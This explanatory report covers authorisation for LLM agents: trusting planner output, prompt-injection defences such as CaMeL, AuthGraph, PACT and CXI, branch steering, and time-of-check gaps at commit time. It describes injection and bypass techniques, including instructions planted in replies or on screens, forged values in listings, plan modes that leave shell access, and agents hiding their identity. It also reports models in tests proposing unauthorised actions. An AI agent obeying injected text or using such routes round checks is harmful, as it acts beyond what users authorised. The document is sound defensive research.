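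Anyone can write anything in a user-agent string, so it is weak evidence of which program sent a request. Comet could use Chrome's string, and a criminal's program could use Comet's. Signed requests, as in Web Bot Auth, would prevent other programs from being mistaken for Comet, but only a token that names both the user and the agent would also show whom the agent is acting for.

Honest identification also makes an agent easy to refuse, which gives agents likely to be refused a reason to hide what they are. Modern Retail reported that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the declared agent that OpenAI's chatbot uses to fetch live information. Disclosure rules would probably work better if platforms also promised not to exclude agents merely for identifying themselves, but Amazon's demands to Perplexity included no such promise.

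### Tracing an undeclared agent

If an agent doesn't identify itself, a platform may want to find both the person it acts for and the company that made it, which takes different clues.

| Clue | What it can reveal | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The user's account | The agent's maker may be using accounts of its own |
| Network address | The maker's servers, if the agent runs there | An agent on the user's computer shares her address |
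| Browser details and pattern of clicks | The type of software | The maker can change them in an update |
| Comparison with a test account | A particular product | The platform has to repeat the test after each update |
| The maker's own records | Both the user and the agent | The platform needs cooperation or a court order |

For the test in the fourth row, the platform's staff install a suspected agent, give it tasks in an account they control, and record how it moves through the pages. They then look for the same pattern in other sessions.

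Perplexity's two products show why a platform needs more than the account to identify both the customer and the company behind the agent. In 2024, orders were placed through accounts that identified Perplexity but not its customers, which Kaba says could make returns difficult. With Comet, the login identifies the customer but not Perplexity.

Detection also produces false alarms. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 10,000 sessions involve an undeclared agent, and a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 90 agents and 99 people, so a platform that blocked every flagged session would lock out more customers than agents. The platform could instead show a warning or request a second proof of identity, but an agent might pass that test or ask its user for help.

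Being able to trace an action to an agent matters to other users as well as to the platform. If a moderator's undeclared agent removed another user's post by mistake, the platform's log would show only the moderator's account. The moderator would be responsible for the removal, but the user couldn't tell whether a person had judged the post or a program had misread a list. The platform might have to ask the moderator, who might not know either if the agent kept no record.

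## Can the agent rely on its planner to settle what it may do?

The simplest way to build Alice's agent is to have the executor delete whatever the planner lists. The planner has already read her request, searched the network and chosen three posts. With this design, only the planner has to interpret "my old posts", and the executor needs no rules of its own.

The case against this design has four premises:

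1. The planner's output is text, and well-formed text can describe an action that nobody has authorised.
2. Posts, pages and messages that other people wrote can shape the output.
3. The planner can make mistakes even when nobody attacks it.
4. The planner doesn't hold the platform's current facts.

If these premises hold, the planner's statement that "this post is the user's" is a claim for the executor to check, not permission to delete anything.

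### How well the premises hold

Alice's request and the planner's list are both text, but her request carries authority because she has rights over her posts. The planner can only pass that authority on. When the executor receives the list, it can't tell which items Alice asked for and which the planner added by mistake.

Checking the form of the list doesn't solve this. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared ways to control agents that read text an attacker could have written. One was a schema, which fixes the names and types of the fields in each call. In 192 test cases, the schema stopped the agents from using malicious tools, but values from the untrusted text still filled the fields that decide what an action does, and every case ended in an unauthorised action.

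Santos-Grueiro also measured how often outside text changes what a model proposes. Given a choice between an authorised and an unauthorised version of an action, open-weight models proposed the unauthorised one in 196 of 300 adversarial cases, and commercially hosted models in 85 of 400. A prompt that explained the policy reduced these figures to 67 and 0. The cases offered the models a tempting wrong answer, so the figures don't show how often deployed agents choose unauthorised actions.

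*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a planner that failed without being attacked. The request called for five separate checks on a computer, but the planner at first scheduled only one step. Later rounds of review filled the gaps. An agent can add a missing search later, but it may not be able to restore a deleted post. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but even a planner that always identified the owner correctly couldn't extend Alice's role at the club after the club had ended it.

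A designer could give the planner current facts by letting it query the platform, but the planner would then read posts and profiles that strangers wrote. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before each action, but a planner that sees the screen also sees any instructions an attacker has put there. Even a planner with full access gets its facts before the executor acts, so they can be out of date by then.

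### What a fixed plan secures

The strongest argument for relying on a planner comes from designs that fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. A leading example, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), uses two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program, which ordinary software then runs. The quarantined model interprets pages and messages while the program runs, but can't change the program. As *SPA* (2026) explains, malicious tool outputs can't directly alter the plan because the privileged model never sees them.

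For Alice's request, the program might look like this:

```
posts = search_posts(name="Alice", about="job")
for post in posts:
    delete_post(post.address)
```

Suppose someone replies to one of the user's posts and tells the agent to delete her whole account. The program contains no call that deletes accounts, so the instruction has no effect. This protection is strong because it doesn't depend on recognising malicious text.

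An attacker might still change the inputs to the planned calls, a weakness that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) identifies in fixed plans generally. CaMeL therefore also controls the flow of data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy uses these records to allow or deny each tool call. For example, a policy could block a call to delete a post if the post's address came from the text of a reply.

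This policy would not protect the stranger's post, because the post's address came from the platform's own search. AgentCap's condition on the source of arguments has the same gap. Whoever writes the policy could add a lookup of the post's owner, which would protect the stranger with or without a fixed plan. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists correct policies and a trusted request among CaMeL's assumptions.

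Adding a test to the program, such as "delete the post if Alice wrote it", doesn't help if the quarantined model decides whether Alice wrote the post by reading it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that untrusted data can't add steps to a CaMeL plan but can determine which of the existing branches runs. The stranger's display name could make the program delete the post, even though the stranger never tried to influence it.

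Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for the deliberate version of this. They found it in their own system, which applies CaMeL's design to computer screens. Because the planner has no access to the screen, its plans must cover many possible situations. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on a test of ordinary computer tasks. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies because the same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

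*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) raises a related problem for websites. A planner can write a complete program only if it has a full list of the available actions and their effects, and neither browser clicks nor a site's raw programming interface provides one. This is less of a problem on a platform with a well-documented way to delete posts.

A fixed plan also can't account for the club's decision to remove Alice, because the planner wrote the plan before then. The program could check her role with the platform before each deletion, but the platform's answer would then determine whether she still had authority.

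### Declaring where each value may come from

One way to separate what the planner proposes from what the agent may do is to set rules for where each value in a tool call may come from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a webpage and email the summary to her boss. The webpage should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A single rule for the whole call would either block the summary or let the webpage change who receives it.

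Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and each role requires a minimum level of trust. A value that combines two sources gets the lower of their trust levels:

τ(v) = min(τ(v₁), τ(v₂)).

In Alice's case, the post's address determines what the agent deletes. A strict rule that required the address to come from her would block all three deletions, because she typed no addresses. A rule that accepted addresses from search results would allow all three. PACT also lets a trusted procedure approve a value for one role, and the ownership check could be that procedure.

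A value shouldn't gain authority just because it reappears in the agent's records. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a rule against this for values that first arrived in text prompting the agent to act. If a reply supplies the address of a post to delete and that address later appears in the agent's history, the second appearance doesn't count as independent support. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) traces the chain of facts behind each value, since the same string can appear in the context by coincidence. For a deletion, the chain should include who owns the post. A planner's note calling the post "mine" would not be good evidence of ownership, even if the agent had copied it many times.

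*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) proposes AuthGraph, which compares two graphs. A planner that sees only the user's prompt and the list of tools builds the first graph, which contains the expected calls and the allowed source of each security-critical argument. The second graph records what the agent did, including any effects of injected text.

In their example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. The first graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search. An attacker has put a false flight code in a hotel listing, and the agent tries to book a flight with that code. The checker doesn't find the code in the flight search results, so it blocks the booking.

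Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo, using 97 user tasks and 629 injection scenarios, and on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks. The results with GPT-4o were as follows.

| Test | Measure | No defence | CaMeL | AuthGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 40% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed without an attack | 79% | 53% | 76% |
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed under attack | 54% | 41% | 58% |
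| AgentDyn | Attacks that succeeded | 39% | 0% | 2% |
| AgentDyn | Tasks completed without an attack | 53% | 0% | 51% |
| AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack | 55% | 0% | 47% |

AuthGraph stopped nearly as many attacks as CaMeL and completed far more tasks. The advantage was smaller with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, where AuthGraph reduced completion on AgentDyn from 50% to 37%. The source rules contributed to the result. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on arguments, the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded rose from 1% to 18%.

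The figures for CaMeL come from a competitor's tests and depend on the set-up. Guerin and Guerin credit it with provable guarantees on 77% of AgentDojo tasks, well above the completion rates that Wang and colleagues measured.

Some tasks require the planner to adapt after the agent has read something. AuthGraph then gives the planner the untrusted text and has it add steps, which can use only tools from a list chosen beforehand. This means the planner is no longer isolated, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could misuse the tools on the list.

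AuthGraph would probably leave the stranger's post unprotected too, because its rule would accept any address from the post search. Let π(t) be the sequence of tools in a run t, together with the type of source for each argument. If t₁ deletes Alice's post and t₂ deletes the stranger's, then

π(t₁) = π(t₂),

so a checker that uses only π must give both runs the same verdict. Wang and colleagues make this argument about attacks on a source that the user told the agent to trust, such as a file containing a contact's email address. They regard such cases as outside the system's scope, and excluded 2 of 60 AgentDyn samples from their results for this reason. The same argument applies to an honest mistake.

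When AuthGraph can't find an exact match for a value, it uses a language model to check whether the value was chosen because of an injected instruction. The model has to approve the value unless it can quote such an instruction. This prevents many false alarms, but it also means the check wouldn't catch an ordinary error by the planner.

### Checking every part of an action

Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter method, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI). It checks the authority for three things: the fields that decide what an action does, the action's exact effect, and the decision to perform it now. All three must refer to the same action before the executor can proceed.

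For example, a coding agent may read a log that identifies the file where a test failed. Trusted code can check the file's path and release it for use in the path field only. The agent can't use the same log to mark a change as approved or to run a command. If the agent proposes a change to the file, a validator has to approve the exact change, and a one-use permission prevents the agent from applying it twice. Santos-Grueiro writes the rule for fields as

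W ↛ X unless W → D → X,

where W is text an attacker may have influenced, X is a protected field and D is a value that trusted code has released for that field.

The AgentDojo test covered 720 episodes under six conditions, and agents completed 199 tasks safely. That total combines the conditions, so it isn't a completion rate for CXI alone. CXI allowed 204 actions after checking their exact effects, and none used a field, effect or decision that lacked authority.

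In a separate test of 400 coding episodes, agents completed 231 safely, and again no unauthorised action got through. Of the rest, 73 failed because the system couldn't parse the agent's output, 61 failed because the agent had no authority for the proposed effect, and 35 ended with an authorised action that didn't complete the task.

The absence of unauthorised actions is encouraging, but the policy determines which actions count as unauthorised. If a policy wrongly allowed Alice's agent to delete any post from a search result, deleting the stranger's post would count as authorised.

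Writing such policies takes a lot of work. For 24 types of action, Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields and write 141 tests for the validators. An initial review found 18 problems, including releases that could reach the wrong field and approvals written in ordinary language.

In a smaller comparison, a simplified version of source checking stopped 12 of 20 attacks, while CXI stopped all 20. Some attacks that got through used acceptable values in an action that should not have happened, such as an unauthorised retry. Both methods allowed all six legitimate actions. Santos-Grueiro designed the cases and built the simplified version, so the results don't show how CXI compares with PACT itself.

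The ownership check fits naturally into CXI. Trusted code could fetch each post, compare its owner with Alice's identifiers, and release the post's address for deletion only if they match. CXI would treat the planner's label "mine" as text an attacker may have influenced, because the planner read strangers' posts before writing it.

### Letting different parties set the limits

KAIJU's gate uses four variables, each set by a different party outside the model.

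| Variable | Who sets it | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy's author | Whether the agent may use the deletion tool |
| Intent | The person or system that starts the task | The highest level of impact allowed for this task |
| Impact | The tool's author | The level assigned to deletion |
| Clearance | An external service | Whether this user may delete this post |

Let t be the tool, p its parameters, u the user, S the set of permitted tools, I the impact, σ the intent level, c the tool's own limit and C the clearance service. The gate allows a call only if

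t ∈ S, I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c) and C(t, p, u) = allow.

Reading has an impact of 0, writing 1 and deleting 2. In one of Guerin and Guerin's examples, a user asks the agent to delete a file while the intent level is 1. Because the impact of deleting exceeds the intent level, the gate blocks the call before the tool runs, and rewording the plan cannot raise that level.

If Alice's agent has an intent level of 2, only the clearance check can distinguish the three posts, because all three calls use the same tool and have the same impact. The clearance service receives the post's address and the user's identity, so it can compare the post's owner with Alice and check her current role. If it doesn't respond, the gate refuses the call. Guerin and Guerin are right that no single failure can bypass all four variables, but one failure can be enough to cause harm. If the clearance service wrongly approved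 the call on the stranger's post, the other three variables would not prevent the deletion.

Guerin and Guerin measured speed and task completion but reported no attack tests, so KAIJU has no attack-success rate to compare with AuthGraph's. On 127 research questions, KAIJU answered 15.7% correctly, compared with 12.6% for an agent that chose its steps one at a time. KAIJU also completed 10 of 10 difficult astronomy calculations, while the other agent completed 8. These results suggest that the overall design can do useful work, but they provide little evidence about the gate's effect on security.

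KAIJU also hides the reason for a refusal from its models, so that an attacker cannot use them to learn the limits of the policy. The system may therefore treat a forbidden deletion as a technical failure and try another tool. It is designed to finish without asking the user. That would be a poor choice for the club's post, since only Alice can say whether she meant to include it.

### A planner's name doesn't limit its authority

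A product may offer a planning mode that sounds unable to change anything. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines what such modes allow in three coding agents. It lists 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and determines which participants could bring about each one. The paper uses "authority" to mean what the system permits in practice, which may differ from what the user is entitled to do.

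OpenCode has a Build mode for ordinary work and a Plan mode that blocks its usual file-editing tool. The same 537 outcomes were possible in both modes, and a single participant could produce each one without the user's involvement. Plan mode did not prevent the agent from changing files, because it could still use shell commands or delegate work to other agents that had shell access.

Google's Gemini CLI, by contrast, removes the shell in its planning mode, and only 76 of the 599 outcomes remained possible. The two products use the same name for modes with very different powers. Chen and colleagues measured what the agents could do, not how often they did it, so the result doesn't show that OpenCode's planner regularly changes files.

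Alice's agent could have the same weakness. If its designer removed the deletion tool but left the planner a browser logged in to her account, the planner could still delete posts through the browser. The same check therefore has to cover every way of deleting a post.

### The cost of checking

Repeated checks could slow the agent down and block useful work. The delay depends mostly on whether the check uses a language model. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from the company that develops a gate of the same name, reports a median delay of 2.24 milliseconds per decision and 9.61 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. At the median delay, checking 300 deletions would take about 0.7 seconds. These figures come from a single computer and don't include the time needed to ask a platform about each post.

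Checks that use language models take longer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the average task took 5.3 seconds without a defence, 9.9 seconds with AuthGraph and 49 seconds with CaMeL. A user waiting for a reply would notice the difference, but a few extra seconds matter less when an agent is deleting posts in the background.

The loss of useful work is a more serious objection. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks in those tests. On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack with its three strongest models but completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. One reason is that software has to infer what each argument does and where its value came from. Fan and colleagues found that, on 20 real tools, PACT identified the role correctly 87.1% of the time and the source 77.4% of the time. In uncertain cases, it defaults to the less trusted source, which protects the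 user but can block a legitimate action.

An ownership check should cause fewer false refusals, because it compares two identifiers instead of inferring where a value came from. After a refusal, the agent can skip the stranger's post, continue with Alice's, and tell her at the end which posts it skipped.

### Alice's list

Suppose the planner returns its three addresses, each labelled "mine". The table compares what would happen under the program shown earlier, under a rule that accepts any address from the post search, and under a gate that queries the platform about each post.

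| Post | Fixed plan | Source rule | Gate that asks the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Alice's account | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| On the club's account | Deleted if the login still works | Deleted if the login still works | Deleted only if Alice confirms it and still has the role |
| On the stranger's account | Agent attempts deletion | Agent attempts deletion | Refused |

The platform would probably reject an attempt to delete the stranger's post from Alice's account, unless the post were in a group she moderates.

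The executor can still use the planner's labels as a guide to which posts might interest Alice. But a stranger's post among the labelled posts is a reason to doubt the rest of the list. The planner may have searched by display name and so missed some of Alice's posts as well as including someone else's. The agent could show Alice the corrected list before deleting anything.

The label on the club's post may have been reasonable when the planner wrote it, because Alice was still an administrator. Checking the post's owner again wouldn't reveal her removal, and even the platform's record of her role may be out of date if the executor retrieved it at the start of the task.

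## What has to be checked at the moment an action takes effect?

At 10:00:00, Alice's executor checks with the platform whether she is still an administrator of the club, and the platform confirms it. At 10:00:02, the club removes her. At 10:00:03, the executor relies on the earlier result and deletes the club's post, although Alice is no longer an administrator.

Security engineers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap when a program checks a fact and then acts after the fact has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of such gaps in language-model agents. Agents are prone to them because they often plan, call other tools or wait for a person between reading a permission and using it. A web page can also change between a browser agent's plan and its action (*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, 2026).

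Sometimes only the permission changes before an action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a case in which an agent prepares a software release and the owner then withdraws the only approval for it. The software and its destination stay the same, so a check of their versions passes and the service publishes the release without authority.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes the opposite case. One session reads a file and queues a change for approval. A second session gets its own approval and saves a newer version. The first approval then comes through, and nobody revokes it. The software rechecks the user, the file path and the type of operation, but not the file's version, so it overwrites the newer text.

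Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls the same gap in delegated authority "Governance TOCTOU" (time-of-check to time-of-use). Many systems check authority when they issue a credential or start a session. Bucci argues that a person who loses authority midway stops, while an agent carries on unless something stops it. People also carry on when nobody tells them they have lost authority, but an agent can do far more in the meantime. Renewing the credential doesn't help, because a fresh token doesn't show that the task still has a purpose. Bucci wants systems to check authority at the moment of action and to refuse when they can't establish it. Emergency systems may need to continue instead, but their designers should justify that choice explicitly.

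The principle is older than AI agents. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) cites Zanzibar, a large authorisation system that preserves the order of changes to permissions and content, and UCON, a model that re-evaluates rights while someone is using them. For an agent, a designer also has to decide which facts to check and which source to trust for each.

### The five parts of a justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, which requires at least one complete, current justification for the exact change at the commit point. A justification has up to five parts.

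| Part | What must be true | Who attests it | For the club's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, g | A live approval covers this exact change | The user or a policy service | Alice's approval of the deletion |
| Premises, P | The facts on which the approval depends are still current | The service that holds each fact | Alice's role at the club and the post's version |
| Dependencies, O | Earlier steps have finished | The approval service or the software coordinating the task | The agent has saved a copy, if Alice asked for one |
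| Binding, b | The request matches the approved change | The agent's runtime, the coordinating software or the service that holds the object | The same post, operation and content |
| Eligibility, e | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this route to the change | The approval service or the coordinating software | Alice has not stopped the task |

Let c be the proposed change, with its identifier, target, operation and a hash of its content. Let x be the current state of the services together with c, and let J = (g, P, O, b, e) be a justification. Then

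Valid(x, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e).

The first three conditions concern the evidence. J must contain every part that the policy requires, each part must come from a party the policy trusts for that kind of claim, and every claim must name J. The other five conditions correspond to the rows of the table. Every policy must require a grant and a binding, but it can leave out the other three parts if they don't matter.

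If 𝒥 is the set of justifications available for a change, the service may make the change only if

∃J ∈ 𝒥 such that Valid(x, J).

One valid justification is enough, so losing one approval doesn't block a change that another approval still covers in full.

The language model does not attest any of these parts. The agent can pass along the identifier of a justification, but trusted software obtains the claims directly from the services that issue them. The policy also limits which claims are accepted from each service. For example, an approval service can confirm that Alice approved a deletion, but its claim about the post's version would not count unless the policy also allowed it to make that claim.

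The binding includes the facts stated in the request, such as the post's address. A premise is a fact the decision relies on that isn't in the request, such as Alice's role.

A binding can fail when software translates a name into an address. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a paper by the founders of a security company, gives the example of an approved payment to "merchant:9". A faulty component translates this name into an attacker's bank account and signs the result. The signature shows which component produced the request, but not that the translation was right. A permit issued after the translation would match the request to pay the attacker. *CONTINUITY* therefore requires separate evidence from a trusted directory that the name and the account belong together.

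Requiring an exact match doesn't mean asking the user to approve every action. If Alice gives standing permission to delete her posts from before 2020, the approval service can issue a specific claim for each deletion the permission covers.

### Pooled evidence

Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show why all the parts must belong to the same justification. Someone gives approval 3 for a change while the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8 and receives approval 4, which is later revoked, but approval 3 remains live.

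| | Ticket version it covers | Approval still live? | Version still current? | Complete justification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Approval 4 | 8 | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a program checks each item separately. It looks for a live approval and finds approval 3. It then looks for a claim about the current version and finds the one that came with approval 4. Both are genuine and current, so the program allows the change, even though no live approval covers version 8.

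The error comes from the order of two logical quantifiers. The faulty program tests whether, for every part, some justification supplies a valid claim:

∀ part ∃J: the part is valid in J.

Commit-time authorisation requires one justification in which every part is valid:

∃J ∀ part: the part is valid in J.

To enforce this, each service signs its claim together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. In the mixed bundle, the approval is signed with the identifier of justification 3 and the version claim with that of justification 4, so Coherent(J) is false and the service refuses the action. The mixed bundle would fail for the same reason even if approval 4 were still live, but approval 4's own complete justification would pass.

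This protection depends on how the trusted software assembles the evidence. If the software attached version 8 to approval 3 under a single identifier, the change would pass every test. The software has to take the version from the record of the approval, not from the current ticket. It would be simpler to write the version into the approval itself.

The ticket shows that the mistake is possible, but there is little evidence that it is common. Santos-Grueiro found pooling only in cases built to demonstrate it.

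### Joining the check to the change

Even a complete justification can become invalid just after the service checks it. Checking again immediately before the deletion leaves less time for this to happen, but the club could still remove Alice after the last check. The service therefore has to check the justification and make the change in a single atomic step, so that no other change can happen in between.

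A service can use a database lock to make the check and the deletion atomic. It locks Alice's role and the post, checks the justification, deletes the post, and then releases the lock. If the club tries to remove Alice while the lock is in place, the removal waits, so the deletion happens while she is still an administrator. If the removal comes first, the service refuses to delete the post. Bucci calls this race between using a permission and revoking it unavoidable, but an atomic check ensures that the result is valid whichever comes first.

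Changes to authority must go through the same ordering as changes to the object. *Matoi* (2026), a related design, meets this condition when one database holds both the authority and the object. Its trial with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, does not meet it because authorisation happens just before the software sends its request, so something could still change before GitHub acts. Wang and colleagues, who built the Authorization Closure Graph, acknowledge the same limit. Their system can check an approval just before it calls a service, but only the service's own conditional update or transaction can prevent a change between that check and the write.

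*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows how an agent's tools can remove a safeguard that the platform provides. After an application approves a set of code changes, someone could add more code before GitHub merges the changes into the project. GitHub's native interface lets the application specify the version it approved, and rejects the merge if the code has changed. The agent tool that Santos-Grueiro tested couldn't specify the version. Rereading the code wouldn't help, because it could change after the last reading. An application limited to that tool must either risk merging code that nobody approved or not merge at all.

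The AT Protocol has a similar safeguard for deletions. According to pub.dev's *comAtprotoRepoDeleteRecord top-level constant*, a deletion request can include the content identifier (CID) of the version to be deleted, in a field called `swapRecord`. The host compares this CID with the post's current CID as part of the deletion, rather than relying on an earlier check by Alice's agent. If the post has changed, the host should return an `InvalidSwap` error.

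A second field, `swapCommit`, applies to the whole repository. According to the documentation for the Python library atproto, a batch of writes fails if the repository's current commit doesn't match the one in the request. This check would be too strict for deleting one post, because any new post on the club's account would block the deletion.

Server code on jsDelivr compares the repository in the request with the account in the credentials. Neither field concerns Alice's role, so a login for the club's account would pass. Checking the version protects the club's edits but does not enforce the club's decision to remove Alice.

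A platform can check authority with a counter. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "authority epoch", a number that goes up by one whenever what the agent may do changes. Suppose the number for Alice's authority at the club is 12 when she approves the deletion. Her removal raises it to 13, and the platform then refuses any request that carries 12.

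The counter should change only when the authority does. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes an early version of a commit-time check that compared an internal identifier of the authorisation record. The check refused valid actions because the issuing software sometimes created a new record with the same meaning. A single counter for the whole club would cause a similar problem, because appointing a treasurer would cancel Alice's unrelated request.

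### When different services hold the approval and the object

Checking a role and acting on it in one atomic step is hardest when two services are involved. Suppose the club keeps its list of administrators in a membership service and its posts on the social network. The network can look up Alice's role in the membership service, but it can't prevent that role from changing while it deletes a post.

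In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact change.

1. The approval service checks the full justification.
2. It issues a reservation that identifies the original grant, the policy version, the exact change and the version of the object. The reservation also has an expiry time and a nonce, which is an identifier that the service uses only once.
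3. The service that holds the object checks the reservation, makes the change and records the nonce as used, all in one atomic step.

The second service no longer needs to ask the first at the moment of the change. The price is that the reservation can outlive the approval behind it. Let τ be its lifetime, and suppose each service's clock is within ε of the true time. If the approval service's clock runs fast by ε, it sets the expiry time ε too late. If the other service's clock runs slow by ε, it accepts the reservation for a further ε. The change can therefore happen at most

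τ + 2ε

after the reservation was issued. For example, with a lifetime of 10 seconds and clocks accurate to 0.1 seconds, the limit is 10.2 seconds. If the club removes Alice 4 seconds after the reservation is issued, her agent could still delete the post during the next 6.2 seconds.

A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes the reservation more likely to expire before the agent can use it. A longer one doesn't help if the object changes, because the reservation covers only one version. If several agents hold reservations to edit the same version of a document, the first edit creates a new version and the other reservations become useless.

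The approval service checks dependencies and eligibility only when it issues the reservation. If Alice cancels the task a second later, the reservation remains usable. Blocking its use immediately would require either a reservation that the approval service can revoke or a procedure that makes both services commit together.

In CONTINUITY, the final service checks whether the original authority has been revoked, even if the permit hasn't expired. This avoids the reservation's window if the final service has current revocation data. But in Santos-Grueiro's tests, CONTINUITY allowed a permit for version 7 of a ticket to change version 8, because it leaves the version comparison to the application. A designer who needs both protections would have to combine the revocation check with a version check.

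### When a revocation is complete

A service may report that it has revoked an approval while a request it authorised earlier is still being processed. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro demonstrates this with Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages on several servers. He paused a request just after Kafka had authorised it, then revoked the permission on every server in the test. When the request resumed, Kafka still added its message to the stream.

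The revocation had prevented new authorisations but hadn't stopped an existing one. Santos-Grueiro writes the distinction as

FutureUseClosed ⇏ EffectClosed.

The first term means that nobody can obtain a new authorisation from the grant. The second means that no existing authorisation can still lead to a change that the application's policy rejects. He added a gate to Kafka that blocks new use of the revoked permission and waits for earlier requests to finish before reporting success. In the setup he tested, this closed the gap without delaying unrelated requests.

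Deletions that Alice started may still be running after a message reports that she is no longer an administrator. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats the check at the final service as one requirement in a wider procedure for ending an agent's authority.

### One approval, several actions

A check at the moment of action can pass correctly each time and still let an agent use one approval too many times. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms a $500 transfer. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. The issuer's only record is that the first token was used, so it creates another, and a second $500 leaves the account on the same confirmation.

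Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. A timeout or a restart can cause it, even without an attacker. In their tests, agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs with an uncertain outcome.

The CapLease system keeps a lasting record for each pair of an action and a confirmation. The action's identity includes the user, the operation, all its arguments and the resource. A single transfer works as follows.

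1. **Issue.** The system looks for a record of this action and confirmation. If it finds one, it returns that record instead of creating a new permission.
2. **Prepare.** In one atomic step, it changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" and creates a key for the transfer. If several copies of the agent try this at once, only one succeeds.
3. **Commit.** The agent sends the transfer with the key. When the bank returns a receipt with the same key, the system marks the record as "committed".

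If the reply gets lost after the second step, the agent retries with the same key. A bank that remembers the key returns the earlier result instead of sending the money again. Engineers call such a service idempotent. If N_budget is the number of uses that the user approved, CapLease ensures that

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ N_budget,

where the other terms count the completed changes, the uses admitted for execution and the uses issued. The first inequality holds only if the receiving service is idempotent. Without that, CapLease still limits how many uses it admits, but a retry could move the money twice.

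A revocation can stop the transfer only if it arrives before the second step. Once the record is "prepared", CapLease continues with the existing key, because the transfer may already have happened.

The protection comes from the lasting record. Xu and colleagues built a second version that kept the same record on a server but gave the agent no signed permission, and it prevented the same failures. Both versions must recognise when two requests mean the same thing, even if the amount is "500" in one and "500.00" in the other. They also need the confirmation's identifier to stay the same when the user reloads the screen, because otherwise one decision could count as two.

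Replay matters more when an agent publishes or buys something, because deleting the same post twice usually does no further harm. Replaying a deletion can still do harm if Alice deletes a post, regrets it and restores the identical record at the same address. The restored record would have the same CID, so an old approval could match it again. Commit-time authorisation doesn't use up the original approval unless the application makes it single-use, so Alice's agent should make this approval single-use.

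### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the services in his model make a change only when commit-time authorisation permits it. The proofs depend on several assumptions, each of which could fail in a real system.

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Issuers sign honest claims and never reuse an identifier | Pooled evidence can pass as one justification |
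| The policy lists every relevant fact | A forbidden change can have a complete justification |
| Every route to the change passes through the check | The agent can use a route without a check |
| The check and the change form one atomic step | The service can miss a revocation between them |
| Clocks are accurate to within ε | A reservation can last longer than τ + 2ε |

The policy is probably the hardest of these to get right, and tests of Shu's system, BSC-R, show how much it matters. BSC-R issues a single-use code tied to an exact action and the authority behind it, then compares both with the current state at the commit point. On the test suite that Zheng and Yang wrote for their own system, CONTINUITY, BSC-R handled replays correctly and stopped all 1,200 other invalid changes of the kinds it was designed to detect. But 25% of the suite's 2,560 attacks still led to an invalid change,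 because BSC-R didn't represent the relevant facts. CONTINUITY stopped all the attacks, as one would expect on a suite written for it. The comparison shows which facts each system covers, but not how safe either would be in use.

A policy can also be too strict. If it ties an approval to the version of the whole document, correcting a typo elsewhere can block a harmless change.

The assumption about routes is hard to meet for agents because they often have several ways to do the same thing. *Beyond Policy Engines* points out that a checking program can reject an unsafe request while an administrative or recovery tool still causes the same effect. If Alice's executor had a logged-in browser as well as a protected deletion tool, the proofs would not cover deletions made through the browser.

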